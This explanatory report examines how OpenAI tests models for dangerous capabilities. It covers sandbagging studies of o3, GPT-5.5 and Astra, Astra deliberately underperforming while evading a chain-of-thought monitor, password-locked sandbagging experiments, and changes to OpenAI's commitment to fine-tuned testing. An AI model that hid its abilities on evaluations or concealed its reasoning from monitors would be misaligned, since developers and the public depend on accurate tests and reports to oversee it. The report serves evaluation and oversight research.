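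Version 2 lists sandbagging as a "Research Category", an area that OpenAI studies but doesn't assign High and Critical thresholds. Under this version, OpenAI can respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or by using "a conservative upper bound" of the results from tests in which the model didn't sandbag. The second response requires testers to know which results those are. The first is also difficult, because testers who can't detect sandbagging can't easily confirm that a method has overcome it.

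By the time of o3, there was some reason for concern about sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and the covert pursuit of their own goals, found that both o3 and o4-mini sandbagged in one of its tests when given a goal. o3 did so even without one. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs during its own tests, but cautioned that it wouldn't necessarily show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require looking at the model's internal reasoning.

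In later tests, GPT-5.5 became the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any task designed to test for this. The tasks made it clear to the model that a high score might block its release or lead developers to train the ability out of it, which gave it a reason to do badly if it wanted to avoid those outcomes. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on another task where the incentive was to score below 50%.

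Apollo also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On the task with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it would behave as its developers intend). In some samples it explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception evaluation. In the control samples, which lacked the incentive to do badly, the figure was 0%. Something about the incentive, rather than the questions themselves, evidently made the model suspect a test.

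GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly either because it had no inclination to hide its abilities or because it recognized a test of honesty and behaved accordingly. The figures somewhat favor the first explanation, since the model's good behavior wasn't limited to the samples in which it wrote that it suspected a test. If every sample counts equally, it got about 99% right in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, even if all its mistakes fell in that group.

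But a model can suspect something without writing it down. Apollo's scenario also made the consequences of a high score clear, while an ordinary biology quiz usually doesn't. To sandbag on the quiz, a model would have to work out the stakes for itself, and Apollo's result is little evidence of whether GPT-5.5 would do so. OpenAI saw little behavioral evidence of strategic underperformance, but said the signs of test awareness were a reason not to read too much into the result.

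Test awareness has since become more common. In Apollo's tests of Astra for deception and sabotage, 41.1% of samples contained signs of it, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for this work, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

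OpenAI also tested how well Astra could deliberately underperform when told to. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, this instruction lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate AI monitor then read Astra's chain of thought for signs that it was answering wrongly on purpose. Telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored made little difference to how often the monitor caught it. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberately wrong answers.

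The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did no better on WMDP. Its first layer, given the full transcripts with the instruction to sandbag removed, flagged almost none of the sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Monitoring a model's written reasoning also becomes less useful when the model can do more without it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without written reasoning, could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person around 31 minutes about half the time. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

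A hidden loss of 16 points, like the one on WMDP, would be larger than the gap that kept Astra below the line on ProtocolQA. There is no sign that Astra held back on that test, and OpenAI's experiment measured the ability to sandbag on instruction, not the inclination to do it unprompted. People who have worked with the model disagree about whether it has that inclination. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like. The UK AI Security Institute found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in simulated work at an AI company, and very few refusals to help with it, but Astra might have recognized that the work was simulated.

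Undetected sandbagging would matter most for the two levels that OpenAI decided Astra hadn't reached, Critical in biology and High in AI self-improvement. In biology, the helpful-only model's results are weak evidence against sandbagging. If Astra had been holding back because the subject was dangerous, a version trained to help with everything should have done clearly better, and it didn't. But that version could have kept the same habit for some other reason. A stronger check would be to train the model to excel at the dangerous task, because that training would discourage deliberate wrong answers.

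## Fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task

A refusal-free variant will attempt a dangerous task but may not do it well. Task-specific fine-tuning trains it on the kind of work the test involves, such as finding errors in virology procedures, before testers score it.

OpenAI (2025) unintentionally illustrated the difference in its system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model it released that January. One test gave models computer chores that a laboratory assistant might do. With the same web-browsing software, the ordinary o3-mini never succeeded in ordering DNA from a supplier, while the refusal-free version succeeded 92% of the time. The ordinary model seems to have failed only because it refused. But both versions scored 0% on another chore, which involved AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Removing refusals was not enough for that chore, and the score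 doesn't show whether practice would have helped.

Testers can give the model practice in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect questions with good answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own attempts, so they don't need to supply good answers.

Either kind of training may bring out an ability the model already had but didn't show, or it may teach the model something new. Which of these matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can only send messages to the model is limited to what it can already do. Someone who has stolen the model, or who can fine-tune it as a customer, can also use abilities it can learn with little training. Fine-tuned tests therefore arguably overstate the danger of a model that nobody outside the company can retrain, though OpenAI's first safety policy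 did not take that view.

### The 2023 promise

In version 1 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that its assessment of a model's risk before safeguards should reflect the "worst known case", meaning a model tailored to the area of risk. It would test base models with carefully tailored prompts, and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" (the route by which someone could use the model to do harm), with no safeguards in place. A model that scored high or critical before safeguards was supposed to get stronger protection against theft.

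Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI explained that fine-tuning might draw out a model's abilities in one area of risk without doing much in the others, so it made sense to grade each area separately and to act when the risk in any one of them rose. In the passage about testing, OpenAI promised both extra training and good prompts. But this passage refers to "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements" and gives tailored prompts as an example, so on its own it would let OpenAI use good prompts instead of extra training.

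When OpenAI made this promise, it didn't say how many examples it would train on, how much computing power it would use, or how closely the training tasks would resemble the test. It also didn't say outright that every new model would get its own fine-tuned version, but it is hard to see how fine-tuning an older, weaker model could test the worst known case for a new one.

### Adler's case

Steven Adler knew this policy as an OpenAI employee, but he was not on the team that had to carry it out. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, had led the testing from the company's governance team. He also worked on the Preparedness Framework while on that team.

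In early 2025 he published *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that companies don't test the versions that would matter most, though people might assume they do. These are versions specially trained to show how far a model can go at a task like designing a new bioweapon. A company that never builds one will underestimate what its model could be made to do.

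Adler found that OpenAI was the only leading company that had committed to this kind of testing, which he considered the strongest approach. He called OpenAI's vision "truly laudable", but it wasn't clear to him from the company's public reports that it was following through. He did not say he knew that the tests hadn't happened.

A commenter whose team helped start this field of testing in 2022 was surprised and sad that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm. They remembered warning then that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning didn't eventually become an important part of it. Everyone had agreed, and said they would start with weaker methods and work up to fine-tuning.

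Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because people keep building better software around it. Someone who replied conceded the general point but added that companies sometimes have a version specialized for some field in-house and don't seem to test even that. The objection is a good reason to treat every test score as provisional, but it doesn't justify failing to test a version that the company could build or already has.

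### What OpenAI had published

In April 2025, the Financial Times made the stronger claim that OpenAI had tested customized versions of its models only in a limited way, by fine-tuning an older, less capable model instead of its more advanced ones (reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). OpenAI had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score if fine-tuned. Adler told the newspaper it was great that OpenAI had set such a high bar, but that "the public deserves to know" if the company wasn't keeping the commitment.

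The o3-mini card contains an example of what the Financial Times described. These are some of the results from the test of laboratory chores:

| Model and set-up | AlphaFold task | Finding a published viral genome | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with browsing software | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o1, refusal-free | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| o3-mini, refusal-free | 0% | 100% | 0% |
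| o3-mini, refusal-free, with browsing software | 0% | 92% | 92% |

The card is about o3-mini, but the only fine-tuned model in its comparison is GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. OpenAI said fine-tuned GPT-4o could occasionally complete a task but often got derailed.

Of the 16 set-ups OpenAI compared, only fine-tuned GPT-4o completed the AlphaFold task. It succeeded once in ten attempts, which is weak evidence, since the true rate could be under 1% or over 40%. Still, an older model with extra training did something that every newer model without that training failed to do, so it would be useful to know how a fine-tuned o3-mini would have done.

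The card doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved GPT-4o, because it gives no score for the model in the same set-up without the training. The only other GPT-4o result comes from a set-up with browsing software made by an outside company, Ranger. Measuring the improvement would be a charitable explanation for fine-tuning an old model, since OpenAI could then allow for a similar gain when judging GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI also reported rates of 83% and 92%, which are impossible with the 10 attempts it said each rate came from.

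Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said that its methods included "custom model training" where relevant. It is unclear from the card whether this meant task-specific fine-tuning or only the separate training that made the refusal-free versions helpful.

The missing fine-tuned version of o3-mini could have affected OpenAI's biology rating. OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for chemical and biological threats. It reasoned that the model couldn't enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that models couldn't yet replace. ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to fix faulty laboratory procedures, bears directly on that reasoning. The refusal-free o3-mini scored 18% on it, and the ordinary version scored 23%. The difference is only about five questions and may be chance, but the refusal-free version clearly wasn't the worst case on this test. Both versions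 scored well below the median expert's 42%. Fine-tuning o3-mini on similar procedures would have shown whether practice could close much of that gap.

The Financial Times presented the limited testing as a fact, and OpenAI's reply, as the article reports it, doesn't say that the company fine-tuned the newer models. OpenAI could still have run fine-tuned tests on them without publishing the results.

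### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning. It was confident that its methods were the best it could do, and said it was transparent about them in its reports. The Decoder paraphrased the first point as there being no "standardized requirement", which changes the argument from one that a company may not know how to fine-tune a model for a danger test to one that it doesn't have to.

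The argument about requirements doesn't help OpenAI much. No outside rule required OpenAI to fine-tune anything in April 2025, but it had imposed that requirement on itself 16 months earlier.

The argument about recipes is better, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had no results for o1 or o3-mini. Two competent teams could train the same model on different examples and get quite different scores, and version 1 gave no guidance on which to prefer. That could make results hard to compare with another company's, but OpenAI was still free to choose any sensible method and describe it. The general technique was familiar, since machine-learning researchers have long reported a model's scores after fine-tuning on similar tasks alongside its scores with few or no examples in the prompt. Later in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned o4-mini and then gpt-oss for dangerous tasks without an agreed recipe, in experiments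 that METR (2025) reviewed.

OpenAI wrote in the o3-mini system card that its results were a lower bound, and that more prompting or fine-tuning would probably bring out behavior its tests hadn't. That is honest, and to some extent it is true of any test. But OpenAI had promised to do the fine-tuning, and a warning that it would raise the scores is a poor substitute for reporting the fine-tuned model's results.

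Within days of the reply, OpenAI replaced version 1 with a new policy. According to Fortune, Adler complained that the new policy no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

### What experiments show

It is hard to check whether a testing method brings out everything a model can do, because testers usually don't know the model's full ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a model to answer well when the question included a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the password to measure the model's true ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password and measured how close they came.

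They did this with programming and mathematics problems, explanations of errors in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had learned to imitate one with 1 billion.

Supervised fine-tuning worked with very little data. On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The paper's likely explanation is that a full written solution gives the model much more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

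The demonstrations had to be good, though. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from another weak model, it outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own true ability, however many examples it saw. They pointed out that this weakens the conclusions from a test of Anthropic's Claude 3, in which the company had fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

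Training on demonstrations from one part of mathematics restored performance across the rest, and training on either programming or mathematics could restore the other. This worked even when each subject had a different password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody has good demonstrations but someone can recognize a right answer. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, trained on 64 of its best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never got anything right, which left few correct answers to reinforce.

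These were small models even in 2024, and the locks were artificial. A real model may hide an ability in a more complicated way than checking for a password. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence that the way they built the lock affected how hard it was to remove. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

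Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder and more realistic version in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using Llama 3.3, a model ten times the size. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless they saw a password. It also gave the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones.

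In the next phase, the second team had 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations written by a stronger model. Training on just one correct demonstration of the same test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the training sometimes improved the honest models too.

That confusion is a serious problem when trying to catch a model cheating, but it matters much less in a dangerous-capability test. If one demonstration makes a model better at planning an attack, the higher score is the relevant one, whether the model had been hiding its ability or hadn't understood what the testers wanted.

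Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models not to refuse, and training them on tests where they weren't underperforming. Neither removed the sandbagging. This result is the best experimental reason not to rely on a refusal-free variant alone, since a model can learn to stop refusing and still give bad answers. It also makes the broad recovery in the 2024 experiments less reassuring, and suggests that training demonstrations should come from the same kind of test as the one being evaluated.

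The results don't show how a current OpenAI model would respond to fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues warned that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform of their own accord, and they used only tests with clear right answers. Both sets of experiments measured how much researchers could recover of abilities they knew the models had. They are less useful for estimating how much an honest model gains from being properly trained on a dangerous task, which is the other half of Adler's concern.

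### When prompting is enough

A model that passes the danger threshold with ordinary prompts doesn't need fine-tuning, since extra training could only put it further over.

Prompts can also work well when a model is trying and the task is familiar. They have some use for spotting sandbagging, too. Taylor and colleagues held a practice round in which the first team made only a token effort to disguise its sandbagging models. Prompts and transcripts mostly worked in that round, although one sandbagging model went undetected. These methods failed when the first team trained its models to copy the answers of a real, weaker model.

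Greenblatt and colleagues noted that it is difficult to show with prompts that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a prompt that works. A low score after fine-tuning is much more convincing. Fine-tuning matters most when a model scores just under a threshold.

Fine-tuning doesn't make a low score conclusive. Once a model is better than the experts, no one can write demonstrations at its level. Testers then have to use reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognize success. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, success can be checked automatically. In biology, testers may have to run a laboratory experiment to check whether a model's advice was right, and they can't do that thousands of times.

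### What it costs

People familiar with these tests told the Financial Times that the tests were expensive. Companies have to hire outside experts, build special sets of training data, and use computing power and their own engineers' time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that rising computing costs were squeezing the researchers who test frontier models, and that some had far less time with each model before release. Short deadlines are a particular problem for fine-tuning, because testers have to train each new model before they can start testing it.

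Fine-tuning also creates new dangers. Attackers would want to steal a model with no refusals and special training in virology, and the expert demonstrations used to train it could be hazardous on their own. A specialist hacking model could also do more damage during a test than the models that broke into Hugging Face did. A company can reduce these risks by keeping the specialist version under tight security and deleting it afterwards, but it can't eliminate them.

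Much of the expense, however, comes from trying to teach a model new skills. Checking for abilities it already has may take very few examples. Taylor and colleagues set their limit of 16 demonstrations to represent the small number that people could write by hand for a single test. For ProtocolQA, a company could train the model on 16 of the 108 questions and test it on the other 92, since reusing the training questions in the test would measure memory.

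Adler argued that companies that can't or won't test fully specialized models can still make many "middle-ground improvements". The cheapest may be for a company to run the danger tests on any specialist version it already has, since the training is already done. A company could also reserve full fine-tuning for tests on which a model scores just below a threshold.

The remaining option is to leave a margin. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2023 policy, argued that no small team, however skilled, can bring out everything in a model that the internet will after its release. Companies should therefore assume that others will go beyond what they can demonstrate, and set their thresholds lower to allow for it. A company could get a first estimate of how much lower by fine-tuning one model properly and publishing its scores before and after in the same set-up, which OpenAI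 didn't do with GPT-4o. It would need a separate estimate for each kind of task, and new estimates as its models changed.

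## The April 2025 change to the rule on fine-tuned models

OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, days after the Financial Times reported that the company had done only limited testing of fine-tuned models. The new policy drops the promise to test versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Testers now match their methods to the access attackers are likely to have, and the passage on testing gives fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on their own machines and retrain it as they like.

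### The old and new wording

These are the parts of the two policies that deal with how to test a model's abilities:

| | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The "worst known case", a model tailored to the area of risk | Everything that the attacker OpenAI has in mind could get out of the version it plans to release |
| Fine-tuning | Test versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse | Depends on expected access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |
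| Refusals | No safeguards in place | Almost no refusals, using a separate variant if necessary |
| Prompts and software | Tailored prompts where appropriate | The highest settings and the best available scaffolds |
| Timing | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before deployment, and on a checkpoint during development if forecasts point to a severe risk |

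Version 2 is stricter than version 1 about prompts and software but less strict about fine-tuning. Version 1 required the fine-tuned test however OpenAI planned to release the model, whereas in version 2 the test depends on what OpenAI expects different people to be able to do with the model. The "e.g." makes releasing weights only one example of access that would call for fine-tuning. But the sentence doesn't require OpenAI to fine-tune a closed model, one whose weights it doesn't release.

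A reader of OpenAI's own list of changes would probably miss that it dropped its promise about fine-tuning. There, OpenAI says it is providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and will consider a range of techniques. OpenAI also uses the list to disclose other things it dropped or played down, including the low and medium risk levels, the tracking of persuasion, and safety drills, so the dropped promise would have fitted in. The summary of changes in OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuned models either. Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete.

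Steven Adler noticed the change and wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and was not strictly required. According to a Euronews article, *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), he accepted that people could disagree about whether tests of fine-tuned models were necessary, and thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. He wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off the commitment.

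Adler therefore objected largely to OpenAI making the change "quietly". Zach Stein-Perlman wrote more bluntly in AI Lab Watch that OpenAI had ignored the part of its old promise about fine-tuning. If he is right, the April 2025 change took away a written standard that outsiders could hold OpenAI to, but it didn't weaken the tests themselves.

### The case for matching tests to access

Version 2 gives little explanation for the change beyond the clause about access, but there is a good argument for it. Attackers can use a closed model only through OpenAI's services, where OpenAI can monitor their messages, ban their accounts, and change or withdraw the model. If OpenAI trains a special bioweapons version for a test, that version exists only inside the company, so even if it scores high, nobody outside can use it in an attack.

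If OpenAI acted on that score, it might delay a useful model or restrict biologists' access to it because of an ability that users couldn't reach. Testers also have limited time, and fine-tuning leaves them less of it for jailbreaks and better scaffolds, which attackers can use against a closed model.

With open weights, by contrast, users can train away the model's refusals, and OpenAI can't see what they are doing or take the model back. It therefore makes sense to save the most expensive test for open-weight releases.

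Mowshowitz thought version 2 was a step backwards overall, but he liked the idea of fitting tests to expected conditions. He pointed out that this means OpenAI can clear a model for release only under stated conditions, such as no fine-tuning and a particular set of safeguards, and has to test again if those conditions change.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Version 2 covers significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, if they mean that earlier reports on the model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples include enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights.

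### Where the argument is weaker

That clause matters because access to a closed model can include fine-tuning. Customers of a fine-tuning service supply examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. The customers never see the weights but still get some of the power that comes with having them. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reported in a policy brief that training on just ten harmful examples made ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful requests, at very little cost. It concluded that no existing defense was guaranteed to prevent this, either for open models or for closed ones with fine-tuning services.

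Those are old models, and the experiment was about removing refusals, which tests of a good refusal-free variant already cover. It doesn't show that customers could make a model much better at biology. Still, training a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures would look like legitimate work, and a company might have no reason to reject the training data.

In an appendix to version 2, OpenAI lists fine-tuning among the kinds of access it might give only some users. By its own reasoning, it should fine-tune a model during testing if it expects possible attackers to have that access. But OpenAI decides whether an old report still "reasonably" applies, and its Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that models it fine-tunes from one it has ruled below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have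 increased significantly. That is sensible for a version trained to answer billing questions, but evidence of such an increase in a version trained on virology would most likely come from a test OpenAI hadn't run.

Stolen weights are a bigger problem for the argument, because a thief can do everything that the user of an open-weight model can do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, includes both fine-tuning exploits and unauthorized access to weights among the worst cases that companies should prepare for. OpenAI relies on security to prevent theft, and version 2 requires a set standard of security for High models. If a model scores below High but would score above it after a month of retraining, OpenAI rules it below High on the assumption that outsiders can't retrain it. OpenAI then doesn't have to apply the High security standard, which is meant to stop outsiders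 from getting the weights and retraining the model.

As written, Version 1 avoided this circularity because OpenAI counted the fine-tuned test toward the score that guided its security. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to guard the weights of all its closed models, so the difference in practice may be smaller than the wording suggests.

Methods of getting more out of a model also improve after its release. OpenAI acknowledges this in version 2, which treats any one-time result as a lower bound and promises to take the uncertainty into account. Stein-Perlman objected that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI could estimate one by adding a buffer for what better methods might achieve, but version 2 doesn't mention a buffer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the 2026 document on its legal duties, does refer to "appropriate safety margins", such as treating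 a model as over a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. The access argument partly addresses the problem, since OpenAI can add protections to a closed model when a new technique appears.

OpenAI would have reasons to fine-tune a model for a test even if no customer or thief could ever retrain it. The High threshold for AI self-improvement concerns how much a model would speed up OpenAI's own researchers, who have the weights and can fine-tune the model whenever they want. Closed models can also hide their abilities just as well as open ones, and the experiments with password-locked models suggest that fine-tuning is one of the better ways to recover hidden abilities.

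### Training gpt-oss to do its worst

OpenAI applied the new rule in summer 2025, before releasing two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how a team at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

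The team imagined an attacker with real technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. The attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of additional training. The team used the same reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, which most attackers wouldn't have. It left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the threshold for that capability and had already had extensive training on software and research tasks.

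The team trained the model not to refuse by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and its score on a test of graduate-level science did not drop. OpenAI's biology results for its closed models do not include this kind of figure.

For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, since earlier work had found that browsing greatly improved scores. The training data came from several sources:

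- public question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory work
- OpenAI's own sets, including one on tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that rarely gets written down) made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific
- laboratory procedures from the internet into which o3 had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find
- the web-browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research tool

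The procedures with mistakes were aimed at the model's weakness in troubleshooting, the skill on which it was furthest behind human experts in early experiments.

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and gave it a command line, standard hacking tools and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions. It kept the professional-level puzzles out of training for use in the final test, along with five Cyber Range scenarios.

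Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, the strongest reasoning model that OpenAI had rated below High. They used a refusal-free o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. They used jailbreaks to get past the rival open models' refusals but didn't fine-tune any of those models. They also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, which appears to run on DeepSeek's model, as a rough stand-in for that model with web access.

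### What the training achieved

In biology, the fine-tuned model did well on questions about knowledge and badly on fixing experiments:

| Test | Experts' scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts | Behind |
| Hands-on know-how, multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point ahead |
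| Fixing published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% median; 54% at the 80th percentile | Below both | Behind |
| Fixing unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below | Behind |

For a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online, then introduced errors. The benchmark was meant to rule out a model having simply read the answers.

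SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. OpenAI had already placed o3 close to the High threshold in biology.

The training barely helped in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional puzzles, and its small gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model, including o3, solved any Cyber Range scenario without hints.

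Wallace and colleagues had a plausible explanation. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and neither helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. It mostly failed by wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with its tools, or giving up too early on an approach that was working. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length on the general skills needed to avoid these failures, so a few hundred more puzzles added little.

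The team also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of this raised the score by more than four points. In biology, taking the most common of several answers didn't help either.

It also estimated how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. Its formula for the percentage of puzzles solved was 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The exponent α allows for the model repeating its mistakes. If α is 1, attempts are independent, and if it is lower, extra attempts help less. Fitted to the model's results, the formula gave 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably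 not when trying to stay hidden on a live network.

### Why OpenAI ruled it below High

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. In biology, this was mainly because the model still fell short of experts at troubleshooting procedures. OpenAI added that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory work that requires visual observation. In cybersecurity, the model's failures on the Cyber Range were strong evidence that it lacked skills needed to attack a network on its own.

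The comparison with o3 also supports the ruling. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, even though gpt-oss had been trained on similar tasks and o3, as far as the paper describes, had only had its refusals removed. Such training can raise test scores more than real ability, so the comparison probably favored gpt-oss. But it depends on the o3 ruling being right, and is less reassuring if OpenAI under-elicited o3 when making that ruling.

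OpenAI also decided that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't make openly available models significantly more dangerous in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The existing models hadn't had the same training, so they were probably capable of more than the tests showed, which strengthens OpenAI's point. But the conclusion depended partly on timing, because Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was doing the work, and SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model, which gpt-oss generally beat. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually bring open models to High or Critical.

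They acknowledged ways they might have missed something. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training gpt-oss. They had some evidence that this omission mattered little, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology-related data.

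The study is moderately good news for OpenAI in the wider dispute. OpenAI's most thorough published attempt at task-specific fine-tuning added little to the gains from removing refusals and providing a browser. If that holds for other models, skipping task-specific fine-tuning matters less than Adler feared. But this is one result from a model well below the frontier, and the gain may differ for a model with more knowledge.

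### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its method before it ran the final experiments. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, as long as they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, although it removed a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft.

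METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI fully carried out five of the urgent ones, by METR's count:

- It checked ProtocolQA for problems, found that an earlier version had made models look better than they were, and ran every model again.
- It added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, which is where the procedures with mistakes inserted by o3 came from.
- It published a chart of how scores changed with more computing power per question.
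- It spelled out what money, skill and data it assumed an attacker would have.
- It reported how the model did with only its refusals removed, so that readers could tell refusals from lack of ability.

The ProtocolQA correction shows that tests can overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them. In April, OpenAI reported that o3 beat the median expert, but in the August comparison no model did, including o3.

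OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8. OpenAI said it had acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers. It declined to rerun every test with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and the reasons behind them. It considered this request only partly met. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a High rating could depend on whether a model had to pass that test. OpenAI explained why it found ProtocolQA useful and rejected a suggestion to drop it, but otherwise said that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds fixed in advance.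 It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR hoped that OpenAI would open them to outside scrutiny in future.

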